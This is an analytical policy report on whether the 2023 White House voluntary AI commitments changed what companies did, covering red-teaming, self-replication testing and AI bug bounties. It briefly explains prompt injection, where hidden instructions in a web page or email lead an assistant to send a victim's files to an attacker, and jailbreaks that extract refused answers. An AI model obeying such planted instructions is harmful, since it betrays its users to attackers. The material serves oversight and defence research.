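# Did the 2023 White House AI Commitments Change What Companies Did?

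## What was promised in 2023, and how to tell change from existing practice

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies developing artificial intelligence had made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and trust. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. The commitments carried no penalty for breaking them.

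Most commentary since then has dealt with whether the companies kept their commitments, which is a separate question from whether the commitments changed what the companies did. A company that already tests its models can promise to test them and keep that promise without doing anything differently.

### The eight commitments

The first seven companies agreed to a text of about three pages, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In plain words, each signatory promised to:

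1. Red-team its models for every major release, which means having staff and independent experts try to make a model fail or do harm. The testers were to look at help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, at hacking, at the use of tools and physical systems, at whether a model can copy itself, and at bias.
2. Share information with other companies and with governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and set up or join a forum for common standards.
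3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model (whoever copies them has the model). This meant secure storage, access only for staff who need it, and a programme to detect insider threats.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through prizes, contests or a bug bounty, which is a standing programme of payments for such reports.
5. Help people recognise AI-made images, video and sound, either by a watermark, a signal in the content that software can detect, or by provenance data, a record attached to the file of where it came from. Text was left out.
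6. Publish a report with each significant new model on its abilities, limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety tests. Developers usually call such a report a system card or model card.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy, and protect children.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support public education about AI.

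Some of these commitments are easy to check, such as the one on bug bounties. It is much harder to tell whether a company has failed to prioritise research, and the vaguer a pledge is, the more likely it is that a company's existing practice will satisfy it. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, noted that the companies had not agreed how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model, or how to decide whether to publish a model's weights. A signatory could therefore find a hazard in testing, release the model anyway and still have kept the first commitment.

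### Which models, and who was to check

Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which the White House defined as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. Three days after the signing, Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that this excluded any model no more capable than GPT-4. These commitments therefore covered no model that anyone could use on the day they were signed. A company that stayed behind the leaders could in principle have gone on releasing models for years without the commitments applying to them.

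That wording would have made little sense for the companies that joined in September, few of which were competing to build the most powerful model in the world. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the text for the second round, therefore covered any model more powerful than the best its own developer had yet produced. It also loosened other requirements. Red-teamers had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model’s capabilities and use case", and a new clause made red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy law and existing contracts.

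In both texts the limit on scope applies to only five of the eight pledges, those on red-teaming, weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports. The other three mention no particular models and applied at once. The limit complicates any before-and-after comparison. A company that changed nothing about its testing in the autumn of 2023 may have complied fully, because it had not yet released a model the pledge covered, and by the time it did, much else had changed.

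Nobody was assigned to check whether companies kept the commitments. On the day they were announced, Matt O'Brien and Zeke Miller of the Associated Press reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without saying who would provide it. Fist welcomed the pledges but wanted a way for companies to prove they had met them, because measures that exist on paper, especially in security, can fall well short of ones that work. No such mechanism followed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, called the lack of any monitoring a key design flaw. Only the sixth commitment requires companies to publish anything, so for the rest outsiders depend on what companies choose to disclose.

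The administration described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations in the July text, and as a bridge to government action in September. Companies meant to observe them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Officials told CNN that the companies would begin carrying them out "immediately" (*Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, 2023).

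### Kept, or caused?

Much of the early scepticism was about whether the companies would keep their promises. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, cited the history of social media when he warned of "lip service" in Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023). President Biden had called the commitments "real" and "concrete", but a year later Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* judged that the companies were following them unevenly.

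The dispute over whether the commitments would change what companies did began at the same time but drew less attention. On a call with journalists the day before the announcement, a White House official said that in some cases the commitments would be "a change in the status quo" for these companies, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, which gave no examples. Kevin Roose of The New York Times and other reporters who went through the list that week thought the companies were already keeping many of the pledges. Law firms' summaries for clients also differed in emphasis. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) listed "significant new security testing" among the things the companies had agreed to do. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's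 AI Safeguards* (2023) described red-teaming as "a practice in which many AI companies already engage".

These positions differ less than they seem to. The official claimed a change only "in some cases", so there may have been none in others, and the reporters said "many", not "all". Neither the official nor the reporters specified which pledges changed practice at which companies.

Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review made the fullest attempt in the first year to find out whether the commitments had changed what companies did. For Heikkila (2024), *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, she asked each of the seven original signatories what it had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. She also asked outside researchers for their views. One of them, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, said it was unclear whether the companies would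 have taken the same steps anyway. Her method could not have settled that, because it relied on the companies' own accounts, and a company asked what it has done about a promise will list everything that fits, whatever its reasons for doing it.

Bommasani's doubt is about what a company would have done without the commitments. We can't observe this, so we have to infer it from several kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness.

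### Four kinds of evidence

The simplest evidence is the baseline, meaning what a company was already doing, or had publicly announced, before 21 July 2023. If a company was running a programme in the spring of 2023, the July signing did not start it. This is probably the most reliable evidence available, but it mainly shows which practices the pledges did not create. A pledge may still have kept a company from cutting an existing practice to save money or time, and that effect would leave almost no evidence.

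Timing also helps tell change from existing practice. If a company lacked a practice before the signing and adopted it soon after, the pledge may have been the cause. Timing alone can't establish that, for reasons discussed below.

Attribution is evidence that ties an action to the commitments directly, such as a company's statement that it did something because it had signed. Such a statement is stronger evidence when it is specific and the company had little to gain from making it, but most statements meet neither condition. Wang and colleagues found that eight signatories had discussed their conduct in relation to the commitments, but Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of the companies' claims. Meta, for instance, counted the public release of documents about its models as sharing information with other companies. Anthropic's page tracking its commitments, which Wang and colleagues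 praise for its clarity, lists its promises to the White House alongside those it made under a G7 code of conduct and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. One action often fits several of these promises, so readers can learn from the page that an action fits the White House pledge, but not which promise, if any, prompted it.

The last kind of evidence is a comparison between early signatories and companies that signed late or never signed. If early signatories adopted a practice in late 2023 and similar companies outside the commitments did not, that would be decent evidence that signing mattered, provided the two groups would otherwise have moved at the same pace. That is a strong assumption, because companies that already comply, or easily could, are the most likely to sign. Wang and colleagues found that the first round of signatories generally scored higher than the second. They hypothesize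 that the first group's business practices fit the pledges better, not that the pledges had more time to take effect.

The agreement also left few similar companies outside it to compare with the signatories. Fist observed in July 2023 that the seven signatories included most of the organisations with the expertise and computing power to build frontier models, which made the agreement more significant. If companies outside it copied the signatories, a real effect of the pledges would show up in both groups and the difference between them would shrink.

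### Why timing misleads

Changes in company practice after 21 July 2023 can't automatically be credited to the commitments, because White House pressure began months earlier. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). In April Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies and urged them to consider watermarking. In early May Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A further meeting on cybersecurity followed at the companies' request.

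An action from June 2023 belongs to the baseline when measuring the effect of the signing, but it may be part of the effect of the White House's involvement as a whole. A company that adopted watermarking after talking to Neuberger in April would appear, from the dates alone, to have acted on its own initiative. The signing could then have formally recorded changes that earlier conversations had already caused.

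The public testing of chatbots at DEF CON, a large hacker convention, shows how hard it can be to tell change from existing practice. On a press call in early May 2023, a senior White House official said that major AI companies had agreed to let thousands of people probe their models at the event that August. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI took part, and all four signed the commitments in September. Wang and colleagues later credited each of them with external red-teaming based only on that event. The testing took place after the first companies had signed but before these four had, and it came out of an arrangement that the White House had announced more than two months before any company signed.

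Companies came under more pressure after July. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the British government asked companies to set out their safety policies for an international summit on AI safety that it held at the start of November. The European Union was completing its AI Act, a binding law that applies to American companies selling in Europe. The companies knew about all of this when they signed. Officials had already said that an executive order was coming, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the commitments as a natural complement to measures developed in Europe and elsewhere.

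Six of the 22 points that Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft rest on a document that Microsoft prepared for the British summit. The document establishes only that Microsoft reported these practices in the autumn of 2023. It doesn't show whether the White House, the British government, both or neither influenced them.

Companies also had commercial reasons to do what they promised, which makes it harder to tell whether the commitments changed anything. In the July text, the companies agreed that robust red-teaming is "essential for building successful products", which is a reason to do it with or without a pledge. Fist similarly argued that because training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars, its owner had a strong reason to protect the weights from theft. Customers want to know what a model can do, and rivals publish their results. All 16 signatories reported their models'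 capabilities, and Wang and colleagues attributed this to market forces.

Timing is still useful evidence of a pledge's effect. It is strongest when a company did something unusual soon after signing, the action matched the pledge's specific wording, and neither customers nor other governments were asking for it. Few actions meet all of these conditions.

### What the scores of Wang and colleagues measure

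The study by Wang and colleagues is the most thorough examination of the commitments so far, and people arguing about whether the pledges worked usually cite its scores. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the White House text. The number of indicators per commitment ranges from two, for outside reporting of flaws, to seven, for public reports. Scoring 16 companies took 480 judgements. A company's indicator score is the share of the 30 indicators it met. On average, companies met 16, or 53.3%.

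For each judgement, the researchers gathered blog posts, model cards, technical reports and policies that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports. They also ran an automated search for each pair of company and criterion, and read the results. Two researchers then scored every pair independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. This is weaker agreement than it may sound, because two people who each marked half the criteria as met at random would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the commitments.

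A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. They point out that a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its model weights, and that it never promised to publish the details. For criteria that depend on a particular model, they scored each company's flagship as of the end of 2024, even if that model fell outside the scope of the July commitments. Microsoft's was Phi-4, a small model well short of the industry frontier.

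Besides these limits on how well the scores measure fulfilment, they have a more basic problem as a measure of change. The automated search looked for anything each company had done "since the beginning of 2023" that might fit the criterion. More than six months of that period had passed before the first company signed, and more than eight before the second round. Work from those months earns the same point as work that began after the announcement.

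Two of Meta's points, for supporting research on social problems and for AI education, are based on pages from 2022, and Salesforce's point for protecting children is based on one from 2019. The researchers also gave all four watermarking points by default to each of the eight signatories whose flagship products made no images or sound. This accounts for 32 of the 256 points awarded in total. Giving these points is defensible if the aim is to avoid penalising a company for a pledge that does not apply to it, but they are not evidence that any company changed its practices.

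A company's score can differ widely from how much the company changed, as this example with invented numbers shows. Before signing, Company A already did most of what the commitments describe, while Company B did very little of it.

| Invented figures, out of 30 criteria | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Met before signing | 22 | 5 |
| Met at the end of 2024 | 24 | 14 |
| Indicator score | 80% | 47% |
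| Would have met by then without signing | 23 | 8 |
| Met because of the commitments | 1 | 6 |

Company A has a much better score, but the commitments made six times as much difference to Company B. Subtracting the first row from the second gives gains of two and nine, which overstates the effect of the commitments because it includes improvements that were coming anyway.

For the real companies, Wang and colleagues estimate the second row, and old announcements and model cards can fill in much of the first. No document contains the information for the fourth. Wang and colleagues recognise this and recommend that companies making such commitments in future publish a report after six months on what they did for each one, partly to clarify whether they acted differently than they otherwise would have. The White House did not ask for such a report in 2023.

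## Red-teaming before and after the pledge

Most of the first seven signatories were already red-teaming their AI systems before they pledged to the White House to do so. Several had published accounts of this work, so we can reconstruct much of the baseline, though the accounts differ in what counts as red-teaming. The practice came from computer security, where a red team attacks its employer's systems to find weaknesses. Some early AI red-teaming was of this kind, while other early work looked for offensive or harmful answers. Much less of it dealt with weapons or self-replication, which the White House included in its July 2023 list of risks to test for.

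### The baseline, company by company

Microsoft has the longest record of AI red-teaming. It said in August 2023 that its AI Red Team dated from 2018. In 2020 the company worked with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, on a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, and released a tool that automates some security tests. Before it launched Bing Chat in February 2023, dozens of its security and responsible-AI specialists spent hundreds of hours looking for security holes and other failures, including harmful content. Microsoft staff had already red-teamed GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the product.

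OpenAI's earlier testing came closest to what the pledge later asked for. OpenAI reported in its March 2023 system card for GPT-4 that more than 50 outside experts had probed the model, in fields that included cybersecurity and biological risk. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested early versions for the ability to copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at it. The centre ran similar tests on Anthropic's Claude. It was therefore testing two signatories' models for self-replication, probably the least familiar danger on the White House's list, at least four months before the companies signed.

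Anthropic had also published a large red-teaming study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Its researchers collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. The harms ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical answers, and were quite different from the biological weapons risks that Anthropic later studied with biosecurity experts. Five days after the signing, on 26 July 2023, Anthropic publicly described this biosecurity work, which had begun about six months earlier.

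Google published a report on its AI Red Team on 19 July 2023, two days before the signing (SiliconANGLE, *How Google’s AI Red Team is shaping the future of cybersecurity*, 2023). The company must have known by then what it was about to promise, so the White House may have influenced the timing. The team already existed before the report. The attacks Google listed mostly concerned security, such as extracting a model's training data, poisoning that data or planting a hidden backdoor. Google mentioned a separate group that red-teamed for abusive content, but it did not mention weapons or self-replication in its summary of the report.

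Meta started its AI red team in 2019, according to the press article *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI* (September 2023). The team's early contests invited hackers to get hate speech, nudity and deepfakes past the filters on Facebook and Instagram. These contests tested software that removes content, not models that produce it. The article also reports that Meta hired 350 red-teamers, including outside experts, in July 2023, the month of the signing. They were testing Llama 2, which Meta released on 18 July, before the signing, so their work also belongs to the baseline.

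It is harder to tell whether Amazon and Inflection were red-teaming their models before the pledge. Wang and colleagues base Amazon's point for internal red-teaming on a 2024 progress update in which the company described manual testing of its Titan models by staff. That update doesn't establish when the testing began. If the pledge led any of the first seven companies to start red-teaming, Amazon and Inflection are the most likely, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

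The exercise at DEF CON, the hacker convention, was an early attempt to let outsiders test several companies' models at once. On a press call in May 2023, a White House official described it as the first public assessment of multiple large language models. Participants were to judge the models against the federal Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and AI Risk Management Framework, and the companies would learn of any flaws so they could fix them. A reporter asked whether the testing would continue as new products came out or be a "one-shot snapshot". The official replied only that it was "an important first step".

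### What the pledge added on paper

Almost everything in the first commitment had a precedent at one company or another. It was ambitious because every signatory was expected to do all of it, each time. The White House text called for a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" that gave "significant attention" to every danger on its list, from weapons and hacking to tool use, self-replication and bias. This was a much broader task for a company whose red team had mainly attacked its own security.

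The commitment also didn't specify how many testers a company should use, how long they should work or what would count as a failure. A company could give self-replication "significant attention" without testing for it, by considering the risk and deciding that its model was far too weak to self-replicate.

Microsoft's own list of promises, dated 19 July 2023, separates old practice from new more clearly than the shared text does. Microsoft (2023) promised to "continue" red-teaming its systems before release. It added that experts independent of the product team would test every high-risk system before deployment. If Microsoft itself trained new and highly capable models, one or more outside experts would test them before release, including for dangerous capabilities. For the OpenAI models it sold through its cloud service, Microsoft promised only to refer customers to OpenAI's results.

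Three months after the July pledge, Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) reported that the company had added people to its AI Red Team and written further internal guidance, "advancing our White House Commitment on red teaming and evaluation". The team had also worked on Bing Image Creator, building on OpenAI's tests of DALL-E 3. That model was probably among the first covered by the pledge, which applied to image models more powerful than DALL-E 2.

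Microsoft's update is some of the better evidence that the first commitment changed what a company did, because it links the hiring of more testers to that commitment soon after the signing. The evidence is still fairly weak, since Microsoft did not say how many people it had added, or that it would not have added them otherwise. It was about to put AI into many more of its products, which would have required more testers anyway. It also wrote the update for the British government's safety summit, where it had good reason to present the hiring as fulfilling its promise.

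### Which companies tested

All six companies that answered Melissa Heikkilä's questions in 2024 said they used both staff and outsiders to red-team their models. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues, who accepted only published evidence, gave 7 of the 16 signatories the point for internal red-teaming and 8 the point for external red-teaming.

The internal figure understates how many companies tested, because a company got the point only if it showed that its staff had looked at misuse, societal risks and national security. Six of the nine companies that did not get the point (Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Salesforce and Stability AI) had described red-teaming of some kind. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and two external ones, but scored zero for both because it gave too little detail. Palantir is the only signatory for which the researchers found no red-teaming.

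The external red-teaming figure errs in both directions. Wang and colleagues give Amazon no point and record that they found no relevant evidence, but in explaining its score for a different indicator, they note that its technical report on the Nova models mentions external red-teaming. They also cite DEF CON for seven of the eight companies that earned the point, and it is the only evidence for the four September signatories among them. One public event hardly amounts to a "regime" for all major releases. Without it, the count falls from eight to four, leaving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

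Microsoft also missed the point for external red-teaming. It had written about building up its capacity for outside testing, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether outside experts had red-teamed any of its own models. Such testing was one of the two additions in Microsoft's July 2023 document and the most specific new promise, but Microsoft had not shown publicly that it was keeping it. The promise may not yet have applied, because it covered "highly capable" models and Microsoft's flagship at the end of 2024, Phi-4, was a small one.

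By January 2025, Microsoft's internal team had tested 100 generative AI products, the subject of a paper introduced in the company's *3 takeaways* (2025). The team's founder wrote in SC Media that these included every flagship model on the Azure OpenAI service, every flagship Copilot assistant and every release of Phi. With that much to test, the team would have grown without any pledge. The pledge may have made it grow faster, or made it harder for a product group to skip the tests, but the number of products tested doesn't show whether it did.

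Companies also saw a commercial use for red-teaming. Sven Cattell, who founded the group behind the DEF CON exercise, predicted in the September 2023 press article that firms would soon advertise their models as the safest. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all red-teamed before the pledge and had reasons to continue, so it is unlikely that they did it because of the commitments.

### The missing self-replication tests

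An effect of the pledge should be easier to see in the range of risks companies tested for. The White House text named self-replication. Few customers ask whether a chatbot can copy itself to another server, so a company that had never tested for this had little commercial reason to start. If Meta, Microsoft or Amazon had begun testing for it in the year after July 2023, that would have been good evidence that the pledge had an effect.

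Public evidence that Microsoft and Meta tested their models for the ability to self-replicate is lacking. In July 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses companies' safety work for the website AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that neither company appeared to do so. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company did not specifically test for self-replication, but said it assessed its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. This defence is partly reasonable, because a model that can't break into computers unaided would have trouble spreading that way, but it might still copy itself to a server that someone had rented for it or given it access to.

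Wang and colleagues found much the same gaps five months later. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met their strictest red-teaming indicator, which requires a company to have covered every risk on the list.

| Company | Internal testing | External testing | All listed risks | Gaps that Wang and colleagues identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
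| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Tool use |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Self-replication, tool use |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | Self-replication, tool use |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Autonomy, self-replication |
| Inflection | No | No | No | Full range of risks; weapons testing still "expanding" |

None of the nine later signatories met the indicator either, but it is a harsh test for them. The September version of the pledge asked companies to consider the listed dangers only where relevant, and Adobe, for example, would probably learn little from testing whether its image generator can replicate itself.

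OpenAI's pass is better supported than Anthropic's. The researchers cite the system card for OpenAI's o1 model, where they found external red-teaming on every listed risk. In explaining Anthropic's pass, they mention national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use. Google lost the point for the same omission. Elsewhere they credit Anthropic with publishing evaluations of autonomous replication and hacking, so it clearly tested for more than their explanation suggests. Still, a stricter reading might have left OpenAI as the only company to pass.

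The two companies that passed at the end of 2024 are the two whose models the Alignment Research Center had tested for self-replication by March 2023. Most companies with no record of such tests before the pledge still had none 17 months after it. This is roughly what we would expect if the pledge described what the leading companies were already doing and didn't change what the others did.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon may not have broken their word, because the July text applied only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". If "current" meant July 2023, the best models of Meta and Amazon at the end of 2024 may well have passed that frontier and required tests. If the frontier moved as better models came out, those companies were probably behind it throughout and did not have to run any. Either way, the missing tests count against the idea that the pledge changed their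 behaviour, because a company that wanted to follow its spirit could have run them anyway.

By early 2025 the gaps had begun to narrow, at least in written policy. That February, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each published a framework for handling dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models, as they had promised at the Seoul summit in 2024. Microsoft's covered advanced autonomy, weapons and hacking. Amazon's covered the automation of AI research. Meta's concentrated on hacking and on chemical and biological weapons, so it did not close the gap on self-replication. Google had published a framework in May 2024 that included autonomy among its risks. These frameworks describe what the companies intend to test for and don't show whether they ran the tests. Where these companies widened their lists, the promise they cited was the one from Seoul, which had set them a deadline.

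### How thorough the tests were

Outsiders know least about the depth of the testing. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that even where a company claimed comprehensive red-teaming, "we don't know exactly what they are testing for". Compliance with the first commitment is hard to judge because a company could report either an afternoon with a few contractors or six months with a team of virologists as external red-teaming.

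There is some evidence of serious work. The founder of Microsoft's team wrote that it drew on life scientists and social scientists as well as engineers. Microsoft and OpenAI had also agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release, according to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). That went further than the White House text, which called for testing but didn't specify what companies should do about the results. Microsoft's response doesn't show that the pledge prompted this agreement, and the two companies had strong reasons of their own to make one, since Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models under its own name.

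The best-known complaint about the depth of testing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Transformer, citing a Washington Post investigation, reported that the company had rushed its internal testing in a single week. A whistleblower told the Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch, and said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

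Both accounts could be true, because a team can finish every planned test in a week and still have too little time to follow up on what it found. By comparison, OpenAI said in March 2023, before the pledge, that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer ahead of its release. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the six months included changes to the model as well as tests, and GPT-4o was in many ways a successor to a system that OpenAI already knew well. Still, they don't support the idea that testing became more thorough after the signing.

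A week of testing did not clearly breach the commitments either. The White House expected companies to establish that a product was safe before releasing it, but the July text set no minimum testing period and did not prohibit a company from setting a launch date before it had the results.

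## Bug bounties for AI systems

The fourth White House commitment dealt with flaws that remain after a model's release. Signatories promised either to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who responsibly report weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors", or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounties. To attract reports, companies usually announce when a bounty starts, how much it pays and which flaws it covers. They do most of their red-teaming before release and out of public view, so we can compare practice before and after the signing more exactly for bounties than for red-teaming.

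### What counts as a flaw

Large software companies had been paying people to report security flaws for years before the 2023 commitments. Meta started its bounty in 2011 and had paid out more than $20 million by the end of 2024, according to its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). A typical security flaw is a mistake in a website's code that lets an attacker read another person's messages. The websites that chatbots run on can have the same mistakes, so a company can include its chatbot in a bounty without paying for reports of anything the model itself does wrong.

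Other flaws occur only in systems that use an AI model. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI assistant that reads it follows them, perhaps sending the attacker the victim's files. Security teams can handle this much like a break-in, because there is an attacker, a victim and damage.

Jailbreaks fit less easily into a security bounty. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer meant it to refuse, such as help with making a weapon. The user hasn't broken into anyone's account, and any harm falls on people outside the conversation. The White House's phrase "unsafe behaviors" seems to describe jailbreaks best, but companies have been much less willing to pay for reports of them.

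### The programmes in order

| Date | Company | What it offered to pay for | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | OpenAI | Security flaws, but not unsafe answers | $20,000 |
| April 2023 | Microsoft | Ordinary security flaws in Bing, including Bing Chat | $15,000 |
| 2023, month unclear | Meta | Flaws in its generative AI features | – |
| 12 October 2023 | Microsoft | AI-specific flaws in Bing's AI features | $15,000 |
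| 26 October 2023 | Google | AI-specific security flaws | $31,337 |
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Jailbreaks that work across many topics, by invitation | $15,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | The same, for weapons-related topics | $25,000 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Hijacked AI agents and other abuse, but not jailbreaks | – |

OpenAI's first programme is part of the baseline because OpenAI (2023) announced it on 11 April 2023, more than three months before signing the commitments. TechTarget reported that the programme's rules put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless it also caused a verifiable security problem. OpenAI explained that "model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program", a statement also quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). It did not regard these issues as separate bugs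 that it could fix one at a time.

Microsoft also had a bug bounty covering Bing Chat by April 2023, according to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Opens Bing Chat Bug Bounty Program* (2023). It covered standard flaws, such as ways of getting past a login. On 12 October Microsoft (2023) announced a separate AI bounty. The top reward was still $15,000, but researchers could now earn money by getting Bing Chat to reveal confidential information or by bypassing its restrictions on behaviour or session length, according to ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000*.

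The July 2023 commitments did not yet require Microsoft to do much of this, because Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, which they did not cover. Of the products in the new bounty, Bing Image Creator was the most likely to be covered.

When Microsoft (2023) announced the programme, it credited a research challenge it had held on AI security and its new system for rating the severity of AI flaws, but did not mention the White House. Yet in its update for the British summit that month, Microsoft linked the growth of its AI Red Team to the pledge. The bounty announcement was for security researchers, who had little reason to care about a promise to the government, so the omission is only weak evidence that the pledge played no part.

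Meta opened its generative AI features to bounty researchers in 2023 but gives no month, so this could have happened before or after the signing. In 2024 it specified that bounties for its language models covered privacy and security problems, such as a way to extract training data. Amazon's programme is even harder to date. Amazon takes reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, and treats many problems with a model's answers as responsible-use issues, not security issues.

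### Google's explanation

Google connected its bounty to the pledge more directly than any other company. In September 2023, Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI* listed the company's actions under each commitment. Under the fourth, the company said it had widened its existing bounty to reward people who found vulnerabilities in its AI systems. On 26 October, Google (2023) published the detailed rules on its security blog. The post referred to the September statement and called the wider bounty "one of the most important developments" in carrying out the commitments. It described the aim as "third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities", which repeats the title of the fourth commitment almost in full.

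Google's announcement is good evidence, by the standards of this subject, that the commitments influenced what the company did. Google cited the commitment, its new bug bounty rules matched it, and only three months had passed since the signing. Google could easily have announced the rules without mentioning the White House commitments, as Microsoft had in its own announcement two weeks earlier.

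There are reasons to doubt the explanation. Google gained from being seen to keep a promise to the President, and its September list included work that the promise can't have caused, such as its report on the AI Red Team, published two days before the signing, and its AI principles from 2018.

Google's AI bounty also extended a large existing programme, which had paid security researchers more than $12 million in 2022. Google was adding AI to more of its products, and it would have been strange to exclude those features from the programme. It based the new rules on attacks described in its AI Red Team report, so much of the thinking behind them predates the pledge. In August 2023, three weeks after the signing, Google also held a hackathon alongside DEF CON, where 30 expert bug hunters tested its public AI products. Preparation for the event probably began before the signing.

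By the account Google's own executives gave on the day the rules came out, the company signed the White House commitments because it already believed in bounties. In *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, Richardson and Hansen (2023) pointed to Google's long history of working with outside security researchers and continued, "It's also why we joined other leading AI companies at the White House".

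The two posts don't necessarily conflict. Google may have signed because it liked bounties and then moved faster because it had signed. On this evidence, I think the pledge affected when Google extended its bounty, and how prominently it announced the change, more than whether it would do so.

Other companies' behavior supports this reading. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the rules that 264 companies selling AI products had set for outsiders who report flaws. The rules of 48 companies explicitly mentioned AI. Only 16 companies ever signed the commitments, so at least 32 of the 48 never did. One of these, the project-management company Asana, had accepted reports of prompt injection since June 2020.

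Piao and colleagues also used archived web pages to trace when the rules changed. Seven companies updated their AI rules in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in 2025 up to August. The changes spread across the industry as more companies sold AI products. If the pledge had been the main cause, we would expect a burst of changes among signatories in late 2023 and far fewer elsewhere. Some of the later companies may have copied Google, in which case the pledge had an indirect effect that we can't detect from these counts.

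### Was this commitment widely met?

Wang and colleagues found that the 16 signatories averaged 34.4% on the fourth commitment, which covers outside reporting of flaws, and that eight of them scored zero. The commitment had looked like one of the successes in 2024, when five of the first seven signatories told Heikkilä that they had a bounty for AI systems.

Most of the difference comes from which companies are counted. This commitment has two indicators, so the 16 companies could earn up to 32 points in total.

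| Group | Companies with at least one point | Points earned | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seven signatories | 7 of 7 | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Nine later signatories | 1 of 9 | 1 of 18 | 6% |

Adobe was the only later signatory to earn a point. (The section on companies that started behind takes up why the later group did worse.)

The scoring is also stricter than the commitment. One indicator is for setting up bounties, contests or prizes, and the other is for including AI systems in an existing bug bounty. The White House text joins these with "or", so a company that did only one met the commitment but scored 50%, as Google, Meta, Amazon and Inflection did. If one point is enough, then on the public evidence all seven of the first signatories met the commitment, and only one of the nine later ones did.

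A score of zero is better evidence of inaction here than it is for the security of model weights, because a company that wants reports benefits from advertising its bounty. Wang and colleagues found the low scores especially surprising for this reason. Some zeros may still be too harsh. Piao and colleagues found ten companies with private programmes whose rules were visible only to invited researchers. Salesforce had a bug bounty and cited it as fulfilling the commitment, but Wang and colleagues scored it zero because it had not specified that the bounty covered its AI systems.

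Nvidia also scored zero, although it had earned a perfect score in an earlier test of whether outsiders could report flaws at all. For *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting going?*, Jones (2024) looked up companies' reporting procedures in February 2024 and sent in test reports to see whether they worked. Google also got a perfect score, but most others did so badly that a company could have reached the top five just by listing an email address and answering its messages. Jones found each company's press contact in a few minutes.

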